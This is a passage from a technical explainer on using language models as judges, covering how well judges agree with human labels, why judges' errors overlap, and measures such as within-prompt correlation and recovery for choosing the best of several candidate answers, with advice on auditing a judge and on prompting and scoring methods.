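| Qwen 3 8B (2025) | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

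From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, agreement on correctness doubled but agreement on chat preference hardly changed, probably because people disagree with each other too much for a better judge to match them more often. Zheng and colleagues found that two people agreed 63% to 67% of the time. If they would agree a third of the time by chance, that corresponds to a κ of about 0.45 to 0.5, which most of these judges already reach. Agreement on correctness has no such limit, and it also distinguishes the judges far better. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which measures chat preference, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which measures correctness.

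Norman and colleagues also report that the judges matched 79% to 85% of the human votes on MT-Bench, 34 to 41 percentage points above the judges' κ. Chance agreement, which the paper gives as the reason for the gap, can explain only part of it. If a judge had a one-in-three chance of matching a vote by luck, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.78, not 0.48. The percentages also leave out human ties, which κ appears to count. With ties counted, a κ of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, almost exactly what GPT-4 achieved in 2023.

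These judges ran with reasoning turned off or kept short where the provider allowed it, so the correctness figures may understate what these models can do.

A smaller audit found a similar split between tasks. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax-M2 as judges on four datasets, and added GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro for comparison with other model families. The best accuracy was 90.0% on LLMBar, where one answer follows the instruction and the other strays from it, and 85.7% on PandaLM, a set of general pairwise comparisons. It was 74.2% on human votes from Chatbot Arena and 68.0% on Judge's Verdict, where people graded answers to technical questions on three levels.

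The two lower results don't show that the judges were poor. On Judge's Verdict, the best judge's κ of 0.62 was slightly above the human raters' 0.56. On PandaLM, where people agreed far more, the best judge had a κ of 0.75 against a human 0.92, so there was more room for improvement than on Judge's Verdict even though accuracy was higher.

### Facts, mathematics and strict instructions

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. In most categories, the judge or reward model has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The labels mostly record whether an answer meets a standard, not whether people like it. For factuality, two language models had to agree on the label. For mathematics, Malik and colleagues took the majority answer and checked every item by hand, and for safety they used rubrics and human annotation. For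 precise instruction following, a program checked constraints such as "Answer without the letter u".

The table gives the percentage of prompts on which four general-purpose judges found the good answer.

| Judge | Factuality | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 85.2 | 57.5 | 90.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 89.5 |
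| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 75.0 | 54.4 | 90.3 |

These four models date from 2025, and their successors probably do better. Precise instructions were the hardest category for all four. A good score in one category is a poor guide to the score in another. Claude Opus 4 was the best of the four at factuality and the worst at precise instructions.

A judge's overall results can hide poor performance on precise instructions. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested a compressed version of Qwen3.5-35B on pairs of answers from 485 RewardBench 2 prompts. The judge passed the paper's thresholds overall, but with a strict grading prompt it chose the right answer in only 58 of the 154 pairs about precise instructions (38%), counting ties as misses. A short program can check for a banned letter or a word limit without error, so developers have no reason to leave such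 constraints to a judge.

### Expert fields and specialised ratings

The widest comparison with human ratings is JUDGE-BENCH, which is unrelated to JudgeBench. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) gathered 20 existing datasets with over 70,000 items and gave 11 models the human raters' instructions where these were available. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average κ of 0.28 on categories and an average ρ of 0.50 on graded scores, but agreement varied widely around these averages. The human column in the table compares one rater with the combined ratings of the group.

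| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of generated recipes | ρ | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | κ | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of news summaries (NewsRoom) | ρ | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| English–German translation (2020) | ρ | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Replies in conversation (Topical Chat) | ρ | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | κ | −0.24 | 0.27 |

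On medical safety, for which there is no human figure, GPT-4o's κ was 0.01. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor safety results partly to the models' safety training, because many models gave explanations instead of verdicts. The researchers replaced invalid replies with random ones, which pulls κ towards zero but doesn't explain a clearly negative value.

They also found that, on graded scores, every model agreed better with non-experts than with experts, possibly because both models and non-experts rely on surface features. Every model also agreed better with people about human-written text than about model-written text, the only kind a judge evaluates when it selects candidates.

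Judges from 2026 do reasonably well in expert fields when the criteria are concrete. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three of their makers' cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on yes-or-no questions about whether a response met a particular criterion. The models agreed with a teaching assistant on 76% to 79% of criteria for chemistry answers, and with the majority of raters on 70% to 80% of criteria for chatbot replies about health.

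The three judges did far worse on essays by English learners, which people had graded on five levels. They gave the same level as the human label 14% to 30% of the time, while one human rater matched the average of the other human raters 51% of the time.

### What raises and lowers agreement

A correct reference answer helps a judge most where answers are simply right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, for 20 trials in total. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 trials. That fell to 6 when it had to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate run and then saw its own solution as a reference. The sample is tiny and the judge is old, but the experiment shows that GPT-4 often had the knowledge it needed and was misled by seeing the candidates' wrong working.

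A judge's ability still matters, especially for judging correctness. Yang and colleagues found that going from the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion) raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 68%, while accuracy on PandaLM stayed at about 77% to 78%. A bigger judge is therefore most likely to help when the labels record something it can work out, and may help little when they record taste.

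Unclear criteria lower agreement because human raters often follow conventions that are missing from the judge's prompt. This probably happened with the essay grades. Of the human ratings, 36% were in the top two levels, compared with no more than about 4% for any of the three judges. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters had learned what a top essay by a learner looks like, while the judges applied the description of the top level literally. They inferred this from the errors afterwards and did not test it, for example by showing the judges graded essays.

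Agreement is also low where people disagree with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Among Jev's most confident errors, 72 were on items with several raters, and in 62 of these the raters had disagreed. Some of these errors may therefore be defensible minority opinions.

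Even a respectable agreement rate may reflect something other than good judgement. On LFQA, a set of long answers to everyday questions, three judges matched the human label 65% to 72% of the time. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68%. On HelpSteer2, a set of ratings of assistant replies, always giving the same rating scored 60%, more than any of the three judges.

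### Judges make the same mistakes

Judges' mistakes overlap in practice, which limits how much taking the majority verdict of several judges can raise agreement with human preferences. If the mistakes were independent, nine judges who are each right 70% of the time would reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap with nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on items that 100 people had labelled. Kohli took the majority human label as the truth, marked each model right or wrong on every item, and calculated how strongly the errors of each pair of models were correlated. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation r among k judges into an *effective number* of independent judges:

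effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. On two similar datasets and on pairs from RewardBench, they were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent judges.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, well short of the near-certainty that agreement among nine independent models would give.

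On the first dataset, the panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On the other two sentence datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli concludes that larger panels can't replace independent evaluation. A panel can still help when there are no human labels to show which judge is best. On the first dataset, it beat the nine judges' average accuracy of 67.5% by 4.5 points.

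The correlation between judges' errors varies with the judges and the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.206 for ten open-weight judges on RewardBench, which means the ten provide only as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. When Yang and colleagues sampled Qwen3-1.7B one, three and five times per item on LLMBar, the majority verdict was accurate 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of the time.

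Even a different kind of model may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch tested the three language-model judges on Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded criteria. The judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95% of the errors. On all seven sets of graded criteria, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

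### From agreement to selection

A judge's agreement rate on pairs overstates how often it will pick a good candidate, which is what a developer selecting outputs needs to know. To find the best of four answers by pairwise comparison, a judge must prefer it to each of the other three. If the judge is right in 85% of comparisons and its errors are independent, it gets all three right 0.85³ = 61% of the time. Real errors overlap, so the true figure is likely to be higher. The need to get several comparisons right is probably part of the reason that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. The newer prompts are also harder.

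A single agreement rate also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge by the share of bad answers it flags and the share of good answers it wrongly flags. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are bad. A judge that never flags anything agrees with the labels on 80 answers, as does a judge that flags 16 of the bad answers and 16 of the good ones, but only the second judge can help with selection.

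A judge whose scores agree poorly with human scores can still be useful for selection, because being equally severe on every candidate doesn't change their ranking. Such severity partly explains the poor results on learners' essays, so those results don't show that the judges would choose the wrong essay. Rank correlation, calculated separately for each prompt, would be more informative.

Selection also requires a judge to notice small differences in content. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges ignored changes that shouldn't affect a verdict, such as format, and responded to changes that should. Judges that scored 0.945 on ignoring irrelevant changes scored only 0.319 on responding to relevant ones. They usually noticed when a claim became broader but mostly missed when one became more definite.

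Candidates for selection usually come from a single model, so they differ much less than the answers behind most agreement figures. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's agreement with people was close to 100% when one model was far better than the other, and about 70% when the two were closely matched, even with ties excluded. The lower figure is the better guide to how well a judge can choose among candidates from one model.

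## Testing whether a judge can pick the best candidate

Researchers usually calculate the correlation between a judge's scores and reference labels across answers to many prompts. Recognizing that one prompt's answers are generally worse than another's raises this correlation, but doesn't help the judge choose between answers to the same prompt. Judges are much worse at that choice than their overall correlation suggests.

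### How a useless judge can have a high correlation

Suppose a generator writes four answers to an easy prompt and four to a hard one, and a judge scores all eight from 0 to 100. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Prompt | Quality of the candidates | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90, 0.70, 0.69, 0.68 | 85, 85, 85, 85 |
| Hard | 0.40, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 | 40, 40, 40, 40 |

The correlation between score and quality across the eight answers is 0.94, because the judge gives lower scores to the answers to the hard prompt, which are worse. But the judge can't help choose an answer to either prompt, because it gives each prompt's four candidates the same score.

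Every score is the sum of two parts, the average for its prompt and the candidate's deviation from that average. Only the deviations affect which candidate wins. The overall correlation r mixes the two parts:

r = r_between · √(B_judge · B_label) + r_within · √(W_judge · W_label)

Here r_between is the correlation of the prompt averages, and r_within is the correlation of the deviations. B is the share of the variance between prompts, and W is the share between candidates for the same prompt. When most of the variance is between prompts, r is a poor measure of how well the judge selects. Landesberg (2026) argues in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that any overall correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any degree of success at selection, from none to perfect.

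### Four measures of selection

The *within-prompt correlation*, r_within in the formula, is the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference labels after subtracting each prompt's average score from its scores and its average label from its labels. It is undefined for the judge in the table because that judge's scores never vary within a prompt.

The *tie rate* is the share of pairs of candidates for the same prompt that get the same score. If the top candidates tie, the system has to pick one of them at random.

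*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the candidate with the best label. Choosing at random among four candidates gives 25%.

*Recovery* measures how much of the possible gain the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best candidates − random picks)

Each term is an average quality over all prompts. Recovery is 0% for a judge no better than chance and 100% for a perfect one.

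For the easy prompt above, a random pick has an average quality of 0.7425 and the best candidate has 0.90, so perfect selection would gain 0.1575. A judge that ties the first two candidates gets 0.80 on average, a gain of 0.0575, which is about 37% of the possible gain.

| Judge's choice | Expected quality | Top-1 accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best candidate | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
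| A tie between the first two | 0.80 | 50% | 37% |
| A tie between all four | 0.7425 | 25% | 0% |
| The second-best candidate | 0.70 | 0% | −27% |

Picking the second-best candidate is worse here than picking at random, because a random pick has a one-in-four chance of getting the best candidate, which is far ahead of the others. If the qualities were 0.90, 0.89, 0.50 and 0.50, the same mistake would lower quality by only 0.01, and recovery would be 95%. Top-1 accuracy is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish a harmless miss from a serious one.

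Landesberg shows that within-prompt correlation equals recovery if scores and labels follow a normal distribution and there are no ties. Under these conditions, if the correlation is 0.3, a candidate that scores two standard deviations above its prompt's average is expected to be 0.6 standard deviations above average in quality. Picking the highest-scoring candidate therefore gives 30% of the improvement over an average candidate that perfect scores would give.

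### A benchmark with 5,000 prompts

Landesberg applied these measures to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four candidates: two from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama-405B. According to the paper, the judge was GPT-5, which scored each candidate separately from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
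| Overall correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Tie rate | 66.5% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

This judge achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain, although its overall correlation of 0.47 might persuade a developer to use it. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. With these shares, the formula gives a contribution of only about 0.06 of the 0.47 from the judge's ability to rank candidates for the same prompt. A judge with no such ability would still have had an overall correlation of 0.41, and one that ranked candidates perfectly would have reached only 0.63.

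Ties explain part of the poor result. The judge gave both candidates the same score in two-thirds of pairs, but only 16% of pairs had equal labels. On 99% of prompts, at least two candidates shared the top score. When the judge scored one candidate higher, it agreed with the labels 67.6% of the time.

The ties more likely arose because the judge gave most answers one of a few common scores than because its scoring was coarse. Landesberg attributes them to coarse scoring, since the judge used only about 20 different values, but 20 should be enough for four candidates. In the paper's calculation, moving from a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while five levels lowered it to 40.8%. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, found scores clustered on a few values in a public sample of related data, where 61% of a judge's scores were exactly 0.85. When Landesberg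 had the judge compare two candidates directly, most of the ties disappeared.

### Where the reference labels came from

These results depend on what the labels measure. Landesberg took the labels from an earlier project and does not state who or what produced them. They are almost certainly GPT-5 scores, not the human votes Chatbot Arena is best known for collecting. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes the earlier project, which used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, the same kinds of candidates, and labels from GPT-5. Its project page also names GPT-5 as the source of the labels, with the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano as the judge, and Sood reports the same for the public sample.

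The correlation of 0.47 is puzzling because Landesberg names the same dated version of GPT-5 as the judge, and a model should agree with its own scores far better than that. In a pilot on 40 prompts in the same paper, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% of the possible gain by scoring candidates one at a time.

One possible explanation is that the main results actually describe GPT-4.1-nano. In a separate test against GPT-5.2 labels, Landesberg measured a correlation for GPT-4.1-nano of 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts. Both are close to the main results, although recovery was only 2%. Different grading prompts could also have lowered the agreement. In either case, the 21.0% doesn't show how well GPT-5 picks the answers people prefer.

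Overall and within-prompt correlation also differ when the labels don't come from a language model. Landesberg also tested 512 mathematics problems with 32 candidates each, labelled as right or wrong. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. The two correlations were closer here because 70% of the variance in the labels lay between candidates for the same problem, so differences between problems had less effect on the overall correlation.

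### Other judges and easier candidates

Landesberg tested five other judges on a sample of 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

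Recovery was within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for all five judges, so the simple theory works fairly well here. The overall correlation ranked the judges correctly but overstated how well each one selected. GPT-5.2 is from the same family as the model that probably produced the labels, so part of its large lead may reflect shared preferences.

Adding obviously bad candidates makes any judge look better. Each prompt in the main benchmark also had a deliberately unhelpful answer, which Landesberg had left out. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the other four candidates apart.

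Adding a bad candidate can raise recovery because it lowers the average quality of a random pick. Suppose a fifth candidate with a quality of 0.10 joins the easy prompt from the worked example. A random pick now averages 0.614. A judge that rejects the bad candidate and ties the other four still averages 0.7425, but its recovery rises from 0% to 45%. Recovery is therefore meaningful only when measured on the kind of candidates the judge will face in use.

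Candidates from one generator are often hard for a judge to tell apart. In Sood's sample, GPT-4.1-nano gave both answers the same score in 12 of 14 pairs from two copies of the same system, but in only 2 of 20 pairs where one answer was deliberately unhelpful. Landesberg also ran a pilot in which Llama-3.3-70B wrote all four candidates, GPT-4.1-mini judged them and GPT-5.2 supplied the labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%, compared with 43.6% for the same judge on candidates from different systems.

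The pilot had only 24 prompts, too few to show that selection had failed. In the main benchmark, an estimate from about 500 prompts had a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If results varied as much from prompt to prompt in the pilot, its margin would be about 27 points, so the true recovery could easily have been above 20%.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help. Landesberg adjusted each judge's scores to match the labels without changing the scores' order. This raised the overall correlation by 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because the same candidate still had the highest score.

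Such a correction is useful for comparing whole systems, where errors on individual prompts largely cancel out. According to the *Causal Judge Evaluation* project page, GPT-4.1-nano ranked systems correctly 91% of the time with its raw scores and 99% with corrected ones. A judge can therefore rank systems accurately and still be poor at selecting the best answer to an individual prompt.

### JETTS: selection compared with the greedy answer

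*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents JETTS, a benchmark that tests how well judges choose among answers from a single generator. It covers ten judges (7 to 70 billion parameters) and eight generators (6.7 to 72 billion). For each prompt, the generator wrote one greedy answer and nine samples at temperature 1.0, and the judge chose among the ten.

The labels are mostly objective. Programs ran the code, checked most of the mathematical answers and tested whether responses followed precise instructions. GPT-4o graded one set of mathematics problems against known solutions, and GPT-4 Turbo graded the open-ended AlpacaEval answers.

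Zhou and colleagues measured success by *normalised helpfulness*:

h = (judge's picks − greedy answers) / (best candidates − greedy answers)

Helpfulness is recovery measured against the greedy answer instead of a random pick, which is a higher baseline if greedy answers are better than the average sample. For example, suppose the greedy answer is right on 60% of problems, a random sample is right on 55%, and at least one candidate is right on 80%. A judge whose picks are right on 58% has a recovery of 12% but a helpfulness of −10%. The developer would get more right answers by using the greedy answer, without sampling or a judge.

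The table gives each judge's average helpfulness over all datasets and generators, using the grading method that worked best for that judge. The last column converts this average to approximate recovery, using the score of −0.193 for random choice.

| Selector | Helpfulness | Approximate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 31% |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 31% |
| Best reward model | 0.113 | 26% |
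| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 19% |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 19% |
| Greedy answer | 0 | 16% |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | −0.079 | 10% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | −0.107 | 7% |
| Random choice | −0.193 | 0% |

Even the best judge achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain over the greedy answer. Prometheus-2-7B beat random choice but did worse than the greedy answer, so using it would have lowered quality on average.

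Wu and colleagues had found clear gains over greedy answers with the same judge. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Wu and colleagues tested mostly chat prompts, whereas JETTS is mostly mathematics and code. They also sampled at a lower temperature and averaged many scores per candidate. On AlpacaEval, which both studies used, the judges in JETTS also helped on average.

Judges helped most with instruction following and less with mathematics, and none reliably improved code. Within instruction following, they helped on AlpacaEval but not on IFEval, where a program checks precise constraints. A language model graded AlpacaEval, so part of the gain there may come from preferences the judges shared with the grader.

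A judge's size relative to the generator's also mattered. For mathematics, judges about a tenth of the generator's size did worse than the greedy answer on average, while relatively larger judges did better. Helpfulness was negative at every size ratio for code and positive at every ratio for instruction following. The instruction-following result fits Wu and colleagues' finding that a judge can improve a much larger chat model.

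Majority voting was also hard to beat. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only the two best 70B judges clearly beat it, and only for relatively weak generators. On the harder MATH problems, only SFR-Judge 70B did so, for small and medium-sized generators.

RewardBench scores barely reflected the weakness of small judges. Skywork-Critic 8B was only four percentage points less accurate than the 70B version on RewardBench, but its helpfulness on JETTS was less than a quarter of the larger model's. Zhou and colleagues point out that RewardBench pairs answers from different generators, so a judge can often identify the better one by its style. Answers from the same generator offer fewer such clues.

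Ties were a problem here too. When judges rated the ten answers one at a time from 1 to 5, they often gave many of them top marks, and the most lenient consistently rated all ten equally high. The result could range from very poor to nearly perfect, depending on which of the tied answers the system returned.

The judges and generators in JETTS date from 2024 or earlier, and the benchmark includes no large proprietary judge. Its scores probably understate what current judges can do, especially with code.

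### Research agents and planted errors

Research agents search for information in many steps and then write a long report, so their output is harder to judge than a short answer. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice errors in this output. They used a language model to insert one specific error into a run, such as an invented finding or a citation that didn't support its claim. Two people checked that each edited version contained the intended error and that the original did not.

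In the basic test, the judge scored the original and one flawed version separately, and succeeded if the original scored higher. The best success rates were 45.7% for errors in the agent's reasoning, 54.5% for errors in its tool use and 47.5% for errors in the final report. These figures count ties as failures, so a rate below 50% often reflects tied scores rather than a preference for the flawed version. A selection system would have to choose at random between tied candidates.

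In a best-of-N test, the original had to score higher than every one of four to seven flawed versions. Accuracy was lower than in the basic test, and it dropped more for errors in the agent's working steps than for errors in the final report. Some drop is inevitable, because a single tie or overrated version causes a failure.

Judges did better when they rated only the edited step or passage instead of the whole run or report. For reasoning errors, this raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. A developer selecting among complete runs doesn't know where the errors are, so the judge would have to assess every step, which costs more.

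Planted errors are a hard test because the versions are otherwise identical. Real runs differ in many ways, some of which may be easier to see. The low scores therefore show that judges miss individual errors, but they don't measure how much selection would improve quality in practice.

### How to audit a judge

Results depend heavily on the task, the generator and the candidates, so a developer has to test the judge on the system that will use it.

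1. Collect real prompts and sample candidates with the generator, instructions, temperature and number of samples planned for deployment. Save the greedy answer for each prompt as well. Don't add answers from weaker models, which would inflate the results.

2. Choose prompts at random for human labelling, and label all the candidates for each chosen prompt. Labels for scattered candidates can't show which answer to a prompt was best. The people doing the labelling should see the candidates in random order and without the judge's scores. A second person should label some of the same prompts, to show how far people agree on such similar answers. If the labels are noisy, the candidate with the highest label is often just lucky, and measured recovery will be too low even for an excellent judge.

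3. Run the judge exactly as the deployed system would, and calculate the within-prompt correlation, tie rate, top-1 accuracy and recovery. To get margins of error, recalculate the measures on many random resamples of whole prompts, since candidates for the same prompt aren't independent.

4. Compare the average quality of the judge's picks with that of random picks and greedy answers. If the answers end in a number or an option that a program can extract, compare them with majority voting too.

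5. Decide whether to use the judge, replace it or drop selection altogether.

The second step is the most expensive. In Landesberg's benchmark, estimated recovery was 21.0% (95% interval 18.8% to 23.2%) with labels for all 5,000 prompts, and 23.2% (17.3% to 29.1%) with labels for a random tenth of them. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so 100 prompts would give a margin of about 13 points either way. That is enough to tell a very good judge from a useless one, but not to compare two similar judges.

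Landesberg found that labelling the prompts on which the judge's top two scores are closest made the estimates less precise than labelling randomly chosen prompts. The variance was 1.2 times as high with a quarter of the prompts labelled and twice as high with half of them labelled.

A more promising method comes from Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*. It uses scores from other language models to find a representative subset before anyone labels it:

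- Calculate how well the judge agrees with the other models on the whole dataset.
- Draw 20 random subsets of the size that people can afford to label, and calculate the same agreement on each.
- Send people the subset whose agreement is closest to that of the whole dataset.

Across 15 sets of human ratings, this method reduced the average error in the estimated agreement between the judge and people by 18.7% compared with a single random subset. It needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. The advantage was greatest for very small subsets. With 50 labelled items, the method beat a random subset in only about half of individual trials.

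Unell and colleagues estimated agreement over a whole dataset, mostly as a correlation, which can be misleading about how well a judge picks the best candidate. A developer could adapt the method by drawing subsets of prompts with all their candidates and matching the full dataset's recovery, using another model's scores as provisional labels, but Unell and colleagues did not test this. For an audit with hundreds of prompts, choosing prompts at random is simpler and probably almost as good.

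A smaller first test is to label only the judge's pick and the greedy answer for each prompt, skipping prompts where the two are the same. This shows whether selection improves on the greedy answer, but not how much of the possible gain it misses. If the judge's picks are no better, a full audit is unnecessary unless the developer wants to find out why.

To decide whether to use the judge, the developer should first compare the best candidates with the greedy answers. If the best candidates are barely better, no judge can help much, and the developer should change the generator or the sampling. Otherwise, the judge's picks should beat the greedy answers by more than the margin of error. They should also beat majority voting wherever voting is possible, since voting needs no judge.

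When a judge fails to pick the best candidate, its tie rate helps to show why. If the judge ties often but is usually right when it does prefer a candidate, asking it in a different way may fix the problem. If it is often wrong even when it doesn't tie, the developer needs a better judge.

Landesberg suggests that choosing among four candidates becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This is only a rough guide, because Landesberg also estimates that a correlation of 0.17 is enough for 25% recovery, yet the judge in the paper's main benchmark had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21.0%. Developers should give measured recovery more weight than any such threshold and measure it again after changing the generator, because a judge that improves a weak model's answers may make a stronger model's worse.

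## How to put the question to the judge

A judge that gives two candidates the same score may still be able to tell them apart. The tie can come from the scale, the instructions or showing one candidate at a time, and a developer can change all of these without replacing the judge.

### Why scores tie

Judges use only a few of the values on a scale, so the top candidates in Landesberg's benchmark nearly always tied, and the choice between them was random.

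Rescaling the scores afterwards can't break ties, because a formula that takes only the score as input gives equal scores equal results. Landesberg also tried a formula with the length of the answer as a second input, which did break ties. Recovery (the share of the possible gain over random choice that was achieved) rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points across five judges. But when the adjusted scores differed, they agreed with the labels 3.7 points less often than before, so length was a poor guide to which candidate was better.

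A finer scale does not reliably reduce ties either. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a scale of 1 to 9 with one of 1 to 99 on pairs of answers from RewardBench. With the finer scale, ties fell from 35% to 24% of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o. Models are strongly biased toward round numbers. In one test on the finer scale, GPT-4o gave multiples of five an average probability of 0.036 each, and the numbers next to them 0.002 each.

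### The mean of the score distribution

Before a judge writes its score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable one. An alternative is to take the mean, by multiplying each score by its probability and adding up the results.

In this invented example, a judge rates two candidates from 1 to 5.

| | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely score | Mean |
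|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.20 |
| Candidate B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.75 |

Both candidates get a 4 under greedy decoding. The probability-weighted means are 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.30 = 4.20 for A and 3 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.10 = 3.75 for B, so A wins because of a preference that the judge's written scores don't show.

Wang and colleagues tested this with four judges on RewardBench and on MT-Bench pairs where the human raters were unanimous. The mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench when the judge scored each answer separately, from 1 to 9, without writing an explanation. A tie counts as half right, the average result of breaking ties at random.

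| Judge | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% |

Almost all of the gain came from pairs whose most likely scores tied. On those pairs, the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate. Subtracting a penalty for the chance of a low score raised accuracy slightly further, to 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

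The mean needs no extra calls, but it needs the token probabilities, which some providers don't offer. Others return only the most probable tokens. When GPT-4o scored on the 99-point scale without writing an explanation, the 20 tokens that OpenAI returned covered only about 90% of the probability.

### Written reasoning before the score

Many prompts ask the judge to explain its assessment before scoring, which can make the probability-weighted mean score less useful. Suppose it is unclear whether a missing detail matters. A judge asked only for a score might split its probability between 3 and 5. If it has to explain first, it writes that the omission is either serious or trivial and then puts nearly all its probability on the matching score, so the mean no longer reflects the uncertainty.

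Wang and colleagues found that asking for an explanation narrowed the judge's score distribution in every setting where they measured it. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.101 and 0.060. When the judges gave scores and the researchers took the mean, leaving out the explanation was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. On RewardBench, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 87.4% to 88.0%.

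Small judges did need the explanation when they had to choose the better of two answers. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below chance.

These results cover short explanations by models from 2024 or earlier, and Wang and colleagues tried only one prompt of this kind per setting, so the results don't show that a current reasoning model would judge better without thinking. In the mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes when it solved the problem before grading, so some kinds of reasoning do help. A developer who keeps the explanations can recover some of the judge's uncertainty by sampling several explanations for each candidate and averaging the resulting scores.

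### Criteria and averaged calls

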